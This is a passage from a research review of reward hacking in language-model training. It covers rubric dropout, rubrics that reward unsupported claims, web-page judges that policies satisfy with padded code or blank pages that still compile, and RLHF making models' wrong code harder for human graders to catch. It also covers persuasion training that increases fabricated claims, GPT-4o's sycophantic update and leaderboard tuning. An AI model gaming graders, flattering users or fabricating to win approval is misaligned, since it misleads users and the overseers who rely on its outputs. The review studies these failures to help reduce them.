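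Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, not an established mechanism, that a trick works best when the criteria stay fixed. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted list can satisfy "well organised" on every question at every step. If half the criteria are dropped each time, the trick earns reward only about half the time. Suppose one answer leads its group on a single criterion and another leads on ten. With half the criteria removed, the first loses its entire lead in half the steps, while the second usually keeps about half of its lead. On average, dropout shrinks both leads in the same proportion, but it makes the reward for the single-criterion lead much noisier.

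A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to questions from outside the training data. The figures below are its average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, with and without about 50% dropout.

| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
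| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

For the largest policy, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected also fell, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical score slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the main qualities of a good answer.

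Almost all of these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, dropout on the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine. The first run scored 26.2%, three points above the run without dropout, but the second scored 23.1%, which is no improvement. The two-point gain for the largest policy in medicine is therefore well within the variation between runs. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from a single run.

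Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. In science, the largest policy's score peaked near step 200, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it. By step 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to step 600. The training judge's score doesn't reveal the peak, but occasional checks by a stronger judge would, and Mahmoud and colleagues' gap might.

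Many rubrics contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward numbered headings and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups, so the reward for headings disappears about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points above ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and size. However, the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of two repeated runs of ordinary dropout, and Block Dropout scored slightly below the better run.

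Neither version can supply a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. Both judges in this study also scored answers by rubric, so the gains are weak evidence that a reader without a rubric would prefer the results.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Finding what a rubric omits requires testing the rubric. Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training, and Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether those rubrics reward dishonest answers. They wrote 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence can't support the conclusion requested. One task is to give a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no trials of prevention. An honest answer has to explain that no such figure can be derived.

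In the test, one model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, and a second reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A third model scores that answer and a prepared honest one. A fourth checks the attacking answer against a certificate, a hidden document that lists which claims the evidence permits. The rubric fails if the attacking answer makes a claim the certificate doesn't permit and scores at least as high as the honest one. In the ivermectin case, Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks for "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as proof that the drug had no effect. The attacking answer scored 100 and the honest one 36.

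Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of the 150 tasks in the main comparison. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most robust rubrics and GPT-5.4-mini the least robust, although Opus 5 also served as the attacker and the final checker. Failure rates ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 harder tasks, chosen because rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed on them. Rubrics written to follow the certificates failed on none of the 45. This shows that a safe rubric was possible for those tasks, but the final checker uses the same certificates, which partly guarantees the result.

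Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only somewhat. On the hard tasks, Opus 5's failure rate fell from 36% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%. Chance also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks, some rubrics failed while others did not.

The choice of model for the final check affects the results even more. Qin and colleagues changed only the model that checks the certificate, keeping the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They couldn't establish which checker was most accurate, so a failure rate from this test means little unless the checker is named. They also trained no policy, and their attacker read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't do. The benchmark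 can therefore show that a rubric is exploitable, but not how soon a policy would learn to exploit it during training.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar attack to repair rubrics, and distinguishes missing criteria from criteria that are too vague. In one of its examples, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, a criterion requires a definition without specifying what it must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

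In each round, an attacking model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and a separate check confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change. Each revised criterion must check only one thing, which should reduce the partial credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found for compound criteria.

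The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the improvement came more from better criteria than from longer lists.

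The team then trained three small policies on rubrics from each method. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the two exceptions did not adjust for length or style. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, RubricArmor led the best rival by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points after a correction for length.

These results show better rubrics and slightly better models, but the experiment didn't measure reward hacking. It had no reference panel to track the policy during training, and the team calls its length-corrected results indirect evidence. The same model also serves as attacker, quality checker, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't recognise will probably stay in the rubric.

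## Web interfaces graded on looks and working controls

People who ask for a web page care how it looks, whether the layout makes sense and whether its buttons, forms and menus work. A grader can examine the source code, a screenshot or the running page, but each omits some information.

### What each kind of evidence reveals

A judge reading source code can see that a button has an event handler (the code that runs when someone clicks it), but often can't tell whether it works, since that may depend on other scripts and on data that arrives later. A screenshot shows what a visitor sees, including clashing colours and overlapping text, but only in one state of one page. *The Verification Horizon* lists drop-down menus, dialogs and content that appears on scrolling among the things a fixed screenshot misses. A live session can test all of these, but only for the actions that somebody tries,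 and it takes much longer.

Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, measured how often pages that render properly still fail in use. Their benchmark has 219 tasks and about 3,000 interaction tests. An agent opens each page in a browser, takes up to 15 steps such as clicking or typing, and marks each test as fully, partly or not passed. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of eight models from 2024 and 2025, produced 3D scenes that always built and rendered, but they failed half of the interaction tests outright and fully passed only 30%.

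### A rubric for code and screenshots

The Qwen Team's first judge for web pages is static. It receives the request, the source code, any errors the browser logged, and several screenshots, including one taken after a browser tool has opened the page's collapsed sections. It scores each checklist item from 0 to 10, with instructions to give 2 to 5 points to a feature that exists but doesn't work.

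The team tested this judge on pages that eight models had made for 671 tasks. The checklists average 25.9 items, of which 37.7% cover function, 19.0% content, 13.3% visual quality, 12.9% layout, 9.3% user experience and 7.2% technical matters. Function is the largest category but the hardest to judge from code and screenshots. The instructions include this limitation: "Dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code."

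The team ranked the eight models once by the judge's scores and once by human evaluations. It also counted how often the judge and the human evaluators agreed in individual comparisons, which the paper calls battles.

| Judge model | Instructions | Spearman correlation of rankings | Kendall correlation of rankings | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% |
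| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 36.1% |

Both correlations equal 1 when two rankings are identical. Kendall's is the easier one to interpret:

Kendall correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Eight models form 28 pairs. A value of 0.714 means that the judge and the people agreed on the order of 24 pairs and disagreed on 4, and 0.786 means they agreed on 25 and disagreed on 3. Qwen3.6-Max's apparently large lead therefore comes from agreeing with people on one more pair.

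Ties probably explain how a judge could produce these rankings while agreeing with people only 34% to 41% of the time. If every comparison had a winner, a coin toss would agree with people half the time, and a judge with a lower rate should rank the models badly. But when graders can also call a tie, they can often disagree without picking opposite winners. The paper's account of the experiment doesn't define agreement or specify how it treats ties.

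Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 tasks. They prefer A's page on 30 tasks and B's on 20, and have no preference on the other 50. A judge that averages about 26 item scores rarely produces an exact tie, so it can match the people on 50 tasks at most. If it picks the same winner on 24 of A's 30 tasks and 14 of B's 20, its agreement is 38%. If it also splits the 50 ties 26 to 24 in favour of A, it gives A 56 wins and B 44. The judge and the people both rank A first, because errors in single comparisons largely cancel out over many tasks.

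The judge's errors don't cancel out in the same way during training, because each GRPO update depends on a few comparisons within one group. These comparisons may be harder than the ones in the experiment, since one policy's attempts probably resemble each other more than pages by eight different models do. Random errors only add noise, but if the judge consistently picks the page with more code, the policy learns to write more code.

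The Qwen Team also reports that rubrics made people agree more with one another, partly by making them less likely to prefer impressive pages that don't work. The team says rubrics also brought the judge models closer to people's judgments, but the table can't show this because it includes no judge without a rubric. The two judge models produced nearly the same ranking, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.93, but they come from the same company and could easily share a bias.

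### Longer code under static judges

The team then trained a policy with two static judges, called "visual" and "hybrid", and with an interactive judge. Under the static judges, the policy wrote more and more CSS (the code that controls a page's appearance) and JavaScript (the code that controls its behaviour), which raised its scores. The team classifies this growth in length as reward hacking. Under the interactive judge, the policy's output length stayed stable and its test scores were higher.

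A judge that has to infer behaviour from code can do little more than credit code that looks as if it would work. An elaborate script for a menu may therefore score higher than a short one, whether or not the menu opens. But a page with more features also needs more code, so length alone doesn't prove hacking. The evidence for hacking is the combination of longer output and lower test scores. The team presents these results as training curves and doesn't say which judge produced the test scores. If it was the interactive judge, the policy trained with that judge had an advantage on the test.

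### How the interactive judge works

A natural design would let an agent explore the page freely and choose each action after seeing the result of the last. The Qwen Team rejected this for training because it costs too much and because an early mistake can spoil the rest of the session. Its judge plans the whole session in advance instead:

1. Software loads the page and extracts a structured list of its elements, the state of the browser and the keys that the page responds to. The system also draws up a checklist of critical requirements and details.
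2. A planning model writes the complete list of actions in one pass, choosing from a fixed set that includes clicking, scrolling, hovering, pressing keys and filling in forms.
3. A program carries out the actions in a real browser. After each one it records a screenshot, any changes to the page's structure and any messages in the browser's log.
4. A judge model receives frames from the recording, the source code and the checklist, and scores the page.

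In the earlier example of a settings page with dead switches, the recording would show a click followed by no change. But the planner can't react to surprises. If the first click opens an unexpected dialog, the remaining clicks may miss their targets, and the judge may mark working controls as broken.

The planner probably overlooks some working features when it doesn't have the checklist. In a test on 300 tasks, the team ran new sessions on the same finished pages, with and without showing the planner the checklist. Showing it raised the average Elo rating by about 15 points for both Claude Opus 4.7 and an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons.

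The same test measured how much the ratings vary by chance. Over five repetitions, their standard deviation never exceeded 12 points, and the largest gap between two repetitions was 30.4. Five repetitions are too few to support the team's conclusion that most of the variation comes from page generation for Claude and from judging for Qwen. For Qwen, rescoring the same recordings gave a standard deviation of 11.4, while repeating the whole process gave only 2.8, although the whole process includes the scoring and should vary at least as much. The ratings also average over 300 pages, which hides most of the noise in the single scores that training uses.

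The team also used the judge to choose training examples. An unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus made four pages for each request, and the team trained it to imitate the one that the judge scored highest. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on the automatic benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The benchmark gain is larger than the largest chance variation in the repetitions and corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the earlier version. The human result matters more because it doesn't depend on a model judge. However, the team doesn't report a comparison with training on randomly chosen pages or on pages chosen by a static judge. In its experiment with whole programs, training on randomly chosen examples had produced most of the gain.

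In the last step, this judge still receives the source code, so a policy might gain something by writing code that reads well. The claim that the judge resists padding because its reward comes from behaviour and not from source code is therefore also slightly too strong.

### Rewarding a single signal

The reward signals that take the least compute come from a compiler, which translates a program into a form the browser can run, and a linter, which flags suspicious code. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small applications in React, a JavaScript library for interfaces. When the reward came only from the compiler and linter, about 74% of the outputs on test requests compiled, but a vision model's ratings of their quality stagnated.

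The policy had learned to write just enough of an application to pass the tools' checks. In the paper's example, a request for a crop rotation planner produced a heading and two labelled number fields, then a button whose contents turned into meaningless words. The code compiled, but the browser showed a blank page.

The team stopped this by adding a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that reads the code and scores whether it does what the user asked. With the full reward, more than 90% of the applications compiled, a higher rate than with the compile reward alone. A second judge that scored screenshots further improved the applications' appearance but was not necessary for training.

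Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and do not report what share of the outputs were blank. Their final comparisons also used screenshots, so the experiment shows that the applications came to look better but does not show whether their controls worked. The code-reading judge removed the blank pages that the compiler check had allowed, but it is of the same general kind as the static judges that encouraged longer code in the Qwen experiment, so it could have a loophole too.

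Interaction tests have a different weakness. In the training part of *WebUIProof*, an agent finds the controls on a page, proposes actions to test them and calculates

interaction score = successful actions / attempted actions

A page with two buttons that both work scores 1.0, while a page with ten controls, eight of which work, scores 0.8, even though most people would find it more useful. The formula therefore rewards a policy for building few controls and keeping them simple. When Tsai and colleagues trained with this score alone, the policy did well on interactions but produced visually simplistic pages.

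The agent also counts an action as successful if it produces expected text or another visible change in the page, so a button that opens an empty panel might pass. The paper reports no such case, but a model could exploit this rule even though the judge clicks the controls.

Training on visual scores alone had the opposite result, producing attractive pages that often didn't work. The visual rubric encourages this because up to two of its five points depend on the presence of components such as buttons, charts and filters, which a judge can't test from a screenshot. A third run, rewarded only by a simple analysis of the code, produced pages that built successfully but were neither attractive nor interactive.

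The paper presents these comparisons in a chart, but its main results complicate them. The table below covers ordinary web pages, not 3D scenes, generated by a 14-billion-parameter model. The test score counts a partly passed test as half a pass. The last column divides that score by the share of pages that built.

| Training | Pages that failed to build | Score on interaction tests | Score among pages that built |
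|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 56.3% | 26.1% | about 60% |
| Then reinforcement learning on visual scores | 41.4% | 38.8% | about 66% |
| Or reinforcement learning on visual, interaction and code scores | 36.1% | 41.8% | about 65% |

Visual scores alone raised the test score by almost 13 points, mainly because more pages built. A page that fails to build displays nothing, so rewarding appearance also trains the policy to avoid build failures. Adding the interaction and code scores raised the total by another three points, but pages that built worked no better than before. The extra pages may have been harder ones, which would hide some improvement. Still, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters shows a similar pattern, with about 58%, 56% and 56% in the last column. On 3D scenes, where all of the larger model's pages built, the scores were 32.4%, 36.5% and 37.4%. The evidence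 that visual rewards neglect function, and that interaction tests correct this, is therefore weaker than it appears in the chart.

### Combining the signals

All of these projects end up combining several signals. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, do so for websites with several pages. Their policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, fills in a fixed React template, so it can't easily break the basic structure. A site that breaks the format rules or fails to build earns 0. Any other site earns

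reward = visual score + 0.1 × (1 if there are no logged errors) + 0.1 × (1 if the plan is in the required format)

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns the visual score, from 0 to 5, using screenshots and the user's request. The plan is the reasoning that the policy must write between special tags before the code.

| Project | How training scores appearance | How training scores function | Reported agreement with people |
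|---|---|---|---|
| *BoT-GRPO* | A model rates a screenshot | A compiler, a linter and a model that reads the code | None |
| *WebUIProof* | A model rates screenshots (weight 0.6) | Share of attempted actions that succeed (0.3) and a code analysis (0.1) | 82 to 86 of 100 cases, for the test agent |
| *WebGen-R1* | A model rates screenshots from 0 to 5 | 0.1 if the site logs no errors | Correlation of 0.76 on 101 sites |
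| *The Verification Horizon* | A model applies a checklist to recordings and code | The same checklist | 34% to 41% of comparisons, for the static judge |

*WebGen-R1* does not test buttons by clicking them during training. A button without a handler would log no error even if it were clicked, because no code would run. Suppose two sites both have a correctly formatted plan. The first has a visual score of 4.0 and buttons that don't work, and its reward is 4.2. The second works fully but has a visual score of 3.8 and logs one harmless error, so its reward is 3.9 and GRPO would favour the first.

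Jiang and colleagues knew that an interface can look perfect and still have broken controls, but they left out an interactive agent because it would be slow, compute-intensive and sometimes wrong. Training in *WebUIProof*, which does use an agent, lasted only 100 steps, but each step took 15 to 30 minutes on four high-end processors. The Qwen Team's fixed list of actions is a compromise between these two approaches.

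After training, *WebGen-R1*'s policy had the highest visual score of the models tested, 3.94, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.90. But only 29.2% of its sites passed the benchmark's interactive checks, compared with 57.7% of Claude's. GPT-4o gave the visual scores in both training and evaluation, so the 3.94 is still the proxy reward, not a reference judge's score. GPT-4o also drove the browser for the interactive checks, but these were not part of the reward, so they are better evidence.

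After the policy had imitated 600 example sites, 30.7% of its own sites rendered and 20.1% passed the interactive checks. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 95.9% and 29.2%. It improved rendering much more than interactive function, as expected from the reward's weights. If a site must render to pass, the share of rendering sites that passed fell from about 65% to about 30%. This doesn't prove that the policy learned to fake its controls, because the newly rendering sites may have been more demanding.

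When the team raised the weight on the absence of errors above 0.1, the share of sites that passed the interactive checks tended to fall, at least while the weight on the plan's format was small. This may be because the safest way to avoid errors is to build fewer features, but the team did not test that explanation. Jiang and colleagues mention reward hacking as a danger of badly balanced weights but don't report seeing it.

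Several other safeguards are also precautions against hacks that the papers don't document. In *BoT-GRPO*, the code-reading judge gives a negative score to any answer that isn't written in React, so that the policy can't switch to an easier format. Tsai and colleagues deduct a little for images loaded from other sites. They also add a bonus for richer components and event handling, to discourage minimal pages. That bonus depends on what the code contains, so it might encourage the kind of padding that the Qwen Team observed.

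In *WebUIProof*, as the team moved weight from the visual score to the interaction score, the share of pages on which every attempted action succeeded rose from about 28% to 37%, and the share that built successfully rose from about 58% to 64%. Visual scores were highest when they had most of the weight. Training seems to reward the same interaction measure reported here, so part of its rise could come from simpler pages. The team considered its chosen weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) a balanced compromise, but a developer who cared more about working controls could reasonably choose others.

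The agreement figures in the table can't be compared directly because each measures something different. For *WebUIProof*, people checked the agent that runs the final tests and agreed with its choice of full, partial or no completion in 82 to 86 of 100 cases for each of three models. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Nobody checked the training agent, which proposes its own tests. For *WebGen-R1*, three experienced developers rated 101 sites for function and appearance. The reward's correlation with their ratings was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in them. *The Verification Horizon* gives no agreement figure for its interactive judge.

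## Human graders who are misled

Human raters can be wrong even about tasks that are easy to check. In one case, a robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and raters thought it was grasping the ball. Programs take far longer to check, so a grader with little time is more likely to miss an error. Teams that build automated judges for web pages check them against human ratings, which assumes that people can recognise good work.

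Human grades usually train a language model indirectly, through a reward model that has learned to predict them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy trains against this reward model and may learn to exploit its errors, some of which people may make too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training could win more approval from people without improving the work. They describe their experiment as the first systematic study of the problem.

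### Programs graded in ten minutes

The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate correct solutions.

The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it wrote a rule that imitated human graders. In a pilot study, graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two human graders (0.63). True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

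Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then graded programs that the model had written before and after training. They had 10 minutes per program and could write tests and run the code, but didn't know which version of the model had written each program. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

The study also had a question-answering task, in which 35 other graders had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. The model trained for this task in two runs, each with its own reward model.

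| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes on chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

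Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed problems can't explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it for the programming graders either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten still made more errors, although with so few graders the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

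Rewarding the policy for passing two easy tests teaches it to avoid the errors that easy tests catch, so the programs that remain wrong fail mainly on inputs that graders seldom try. This can happen without the policy intending to mislead anyone. The weak reward was a large part of the problem. When the team instead rewarded programs for passing all the tests, correctness improved and graders' acceptance of wrong programs rose much less.

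### Code that became harder to check

After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the reference tests and the trained model's only 32.6%. The first program was clear enough for a grader to see that it had left out a condition. The second was too tangled to follow, so the grader wrote three tests for it, and it passed all three.

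Graders also looked for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, so graders lost a quick way to reject its programs.

In another case, an incorrect program passed all four tests a grader wrote, and the grader was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the reference tests. If the grader had picked four reference tests at random, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing all four (0.268⁴). The grader's tests were much easier than the reference tests, so a few harder ones would probably have exposed the fault.

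### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the study's code, mainly in the question-answering task. The code cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models didn't receive the story at all. So the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing.

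Chandna's team reran the version that used public votes. With the original set-up, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, and accuracy fell slightly as the reward rose. When they gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the decline also depended on something else they had changed.

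Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real graders can't check long texts either. But their paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice. The question-answering results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

The programming result holds up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could explain some of the loss of readability. These limits are less likely to explain why graders accepted more wrong programs, because training on all the tests, presumably under the same limits, had a much smaller effect on how many they accepted. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or any of the human grading. The finding still depends on one small model, ten graders and an unusually simple reward.

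A newer experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewards a model only for changing a receiver's belief. With a receiver set to be stubborn, the shift in belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. In one set of test games, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. False information was also more common after training with a stubborn receiver than with a neutral one. If this applies to graders, greater scepticism might encourage more fabrication unless the grader can check the claims. But the receivers appear to be models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily people would be persuaded.

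### The GPT-4o update

Users' approval can cause trouble even when nobody is wrong about a fact. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

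The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the handling of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

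OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model trained to please users should do well on all of them. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and planned an opt-in trial phase to collect direct feedback from users.

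Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led real products to mislead people. They doubt that training on feedback from hired graders, who have instructions and no personal stake in the answer, has the same effect. The reactions of people using a coding assistant at work differ from both kinds of feedback, since those people have to deal with the consequences of the code they accept.

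### Public votes on code and interfaces

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone submit a request and vote between two models' anonymous answers. In December 2024 its operators launched WebDev Arena, where voters try two working web applications before choosing one. The software news site InfoQ (2025) reported the launch of its successor, Code Arena, in November 2025. Code Arena's voters see a live preview and the source code, and are asked to consider function, usability, fidelity to the request and appearance. By June 19, 2026, Arena (2026), the company behind these sites, had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models in Code Arena.

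A competing site, Design Arena, gives each request to four anonymous models. A visitor compares their designs two at a time, and each session produces five votes. Its *Methodology* specifies that every vote has equal weight, with no filtering or editorial adjustment.

All of these sites use the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from the votes:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

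A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of the time. The sites convert these strengths to ratings. On Design Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

Voters do notice outright failures. On WebDev Arena, 18% of votes rated both applications as bad, often because the code would not compile or a required component was missing. Only a few models changed places in the ranking when Arena removed duplicate requests, many of them sample prompts from the site's front page, even though this cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473. The site's requirement that models fit their code into a fixed data format had a larger effect. Models gained between 13 and 89 points when they could write freely instead.

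### Length, tone and models tuned to the vote

The best measurements of style come from Chatbot Arena's text answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the statistical model. With length alone, the calculation is in essence:

odds that A wins = (strength of A / strength of B) × e^(w × length difference)

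length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

The votes determine the weight w. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33), while 520 against 500 counts as a small one (0.02). Length had the strongest effect, and headings, bold text and lists had much weaker effects. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

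Tone also affects votes. Arena had a model classify the tone of answers, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Correcting for tone and emojis as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

That version of Maverick is the best-known case of a model tuned to win votes. Surge AI reports that Meta tuned it to top the leaderboard, and that it answered a question about the time with bold text, bulleted options and emojis. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure may overstate how often voters were misled, because Surge AI sells human evaluation and so has an interest in discrediting unpaid votes, and because two people can prefer different answers without either being mistaken.

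Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let a few companies test many versions and publish only the best score. If 27 equally good variants have ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even without any tuning.

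Companies can also train on the votes. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set with similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could reflect better answers, but training on arena data favours companies with more access to it. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend publishing every score, limiting private variants to perhaps three at a time, and applying the same rules to all companies when choosing which models to show or retire.

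Several rankings now correct for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Arena says it audits changes to Code Arena's interface for their effect on votes and compensates for any bias before updating the leaderboard. But these corrections use observational data, and a longer answer may win because it explains more. The problem is greater for interfaces, because appearance is part of what people ask for, and removing its effect entirely would discard some of the quality they wanted.

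Correcting a leaderboard doesn't remove bias from the votes that developers use for training. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could introduce a significant bias towards particular formats.

Votes still carry information about quality. In a draft paper, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, attributes 61% of the average user's gain from newer models to improvements in model intelligence, and the share is 71% for coding. These estimates come from a model of users' choices, so they can't rule out that users overrate some answers, but it would be surprising if votes reflected little except style.

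### Ways to make human grading more reliable

Longer reviews would probably help, but none of these studies varied the time limit. The programming graders used about nine of their ten minutes, which suggests that the limit constrained them. Extra time may not be enough, though, if graders spend it on more easy tests.

Those graders already had tools for running code, and they still gave the wrong verdict on 45.7% of programs after the model was trained. Harder tests are more promising. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect deception automatically by adapting a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

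Specialists can notice problems that ordinary users and tests miss. GPT-4o's expert testers had doubts that the user trial did not reveal, and the open-source maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many AI-written changes that had passed the tests. We can't tell from either case how well specialists resist a model trained to win their approval. The students in the programming experiment were experienced, and the model's training still made most of them less accurate. Another approach is to ask people about code they know well. Copilot Arena, described by Carnegie Mellon University, compares coding models while users work on their own projects.

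Language models can also write critiques for graders, pointing out possible faults in an output. In *Text2Grad* (2025), three people with relevant expertise checked 100 critiques from each of three datasets and judged 94% accurate for code, 86% for general text and 82% for open-ended answers. The critiques were therefore least reliable on the subjective work where graders most need help. These figures measure only whether people agree with a critique. A grader who misses a bug may agree with a critique that misses it too, so agreement doesn't establish that critiques make verdicts more accurate.

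Wen and colleagues list several earlier projects in which models helped graders by writing critiques, generating tests, splitting up tasks or debating each other. According to their paper, most such work didn't test the help on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues did so for critiques in 2022. Wen's team gave its own graders no such help, so it is unknown how much critiques would have reduced the share of wrong programs the graders accepted, which was 47.9%.

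## A coding assistant trained on its users' reactions

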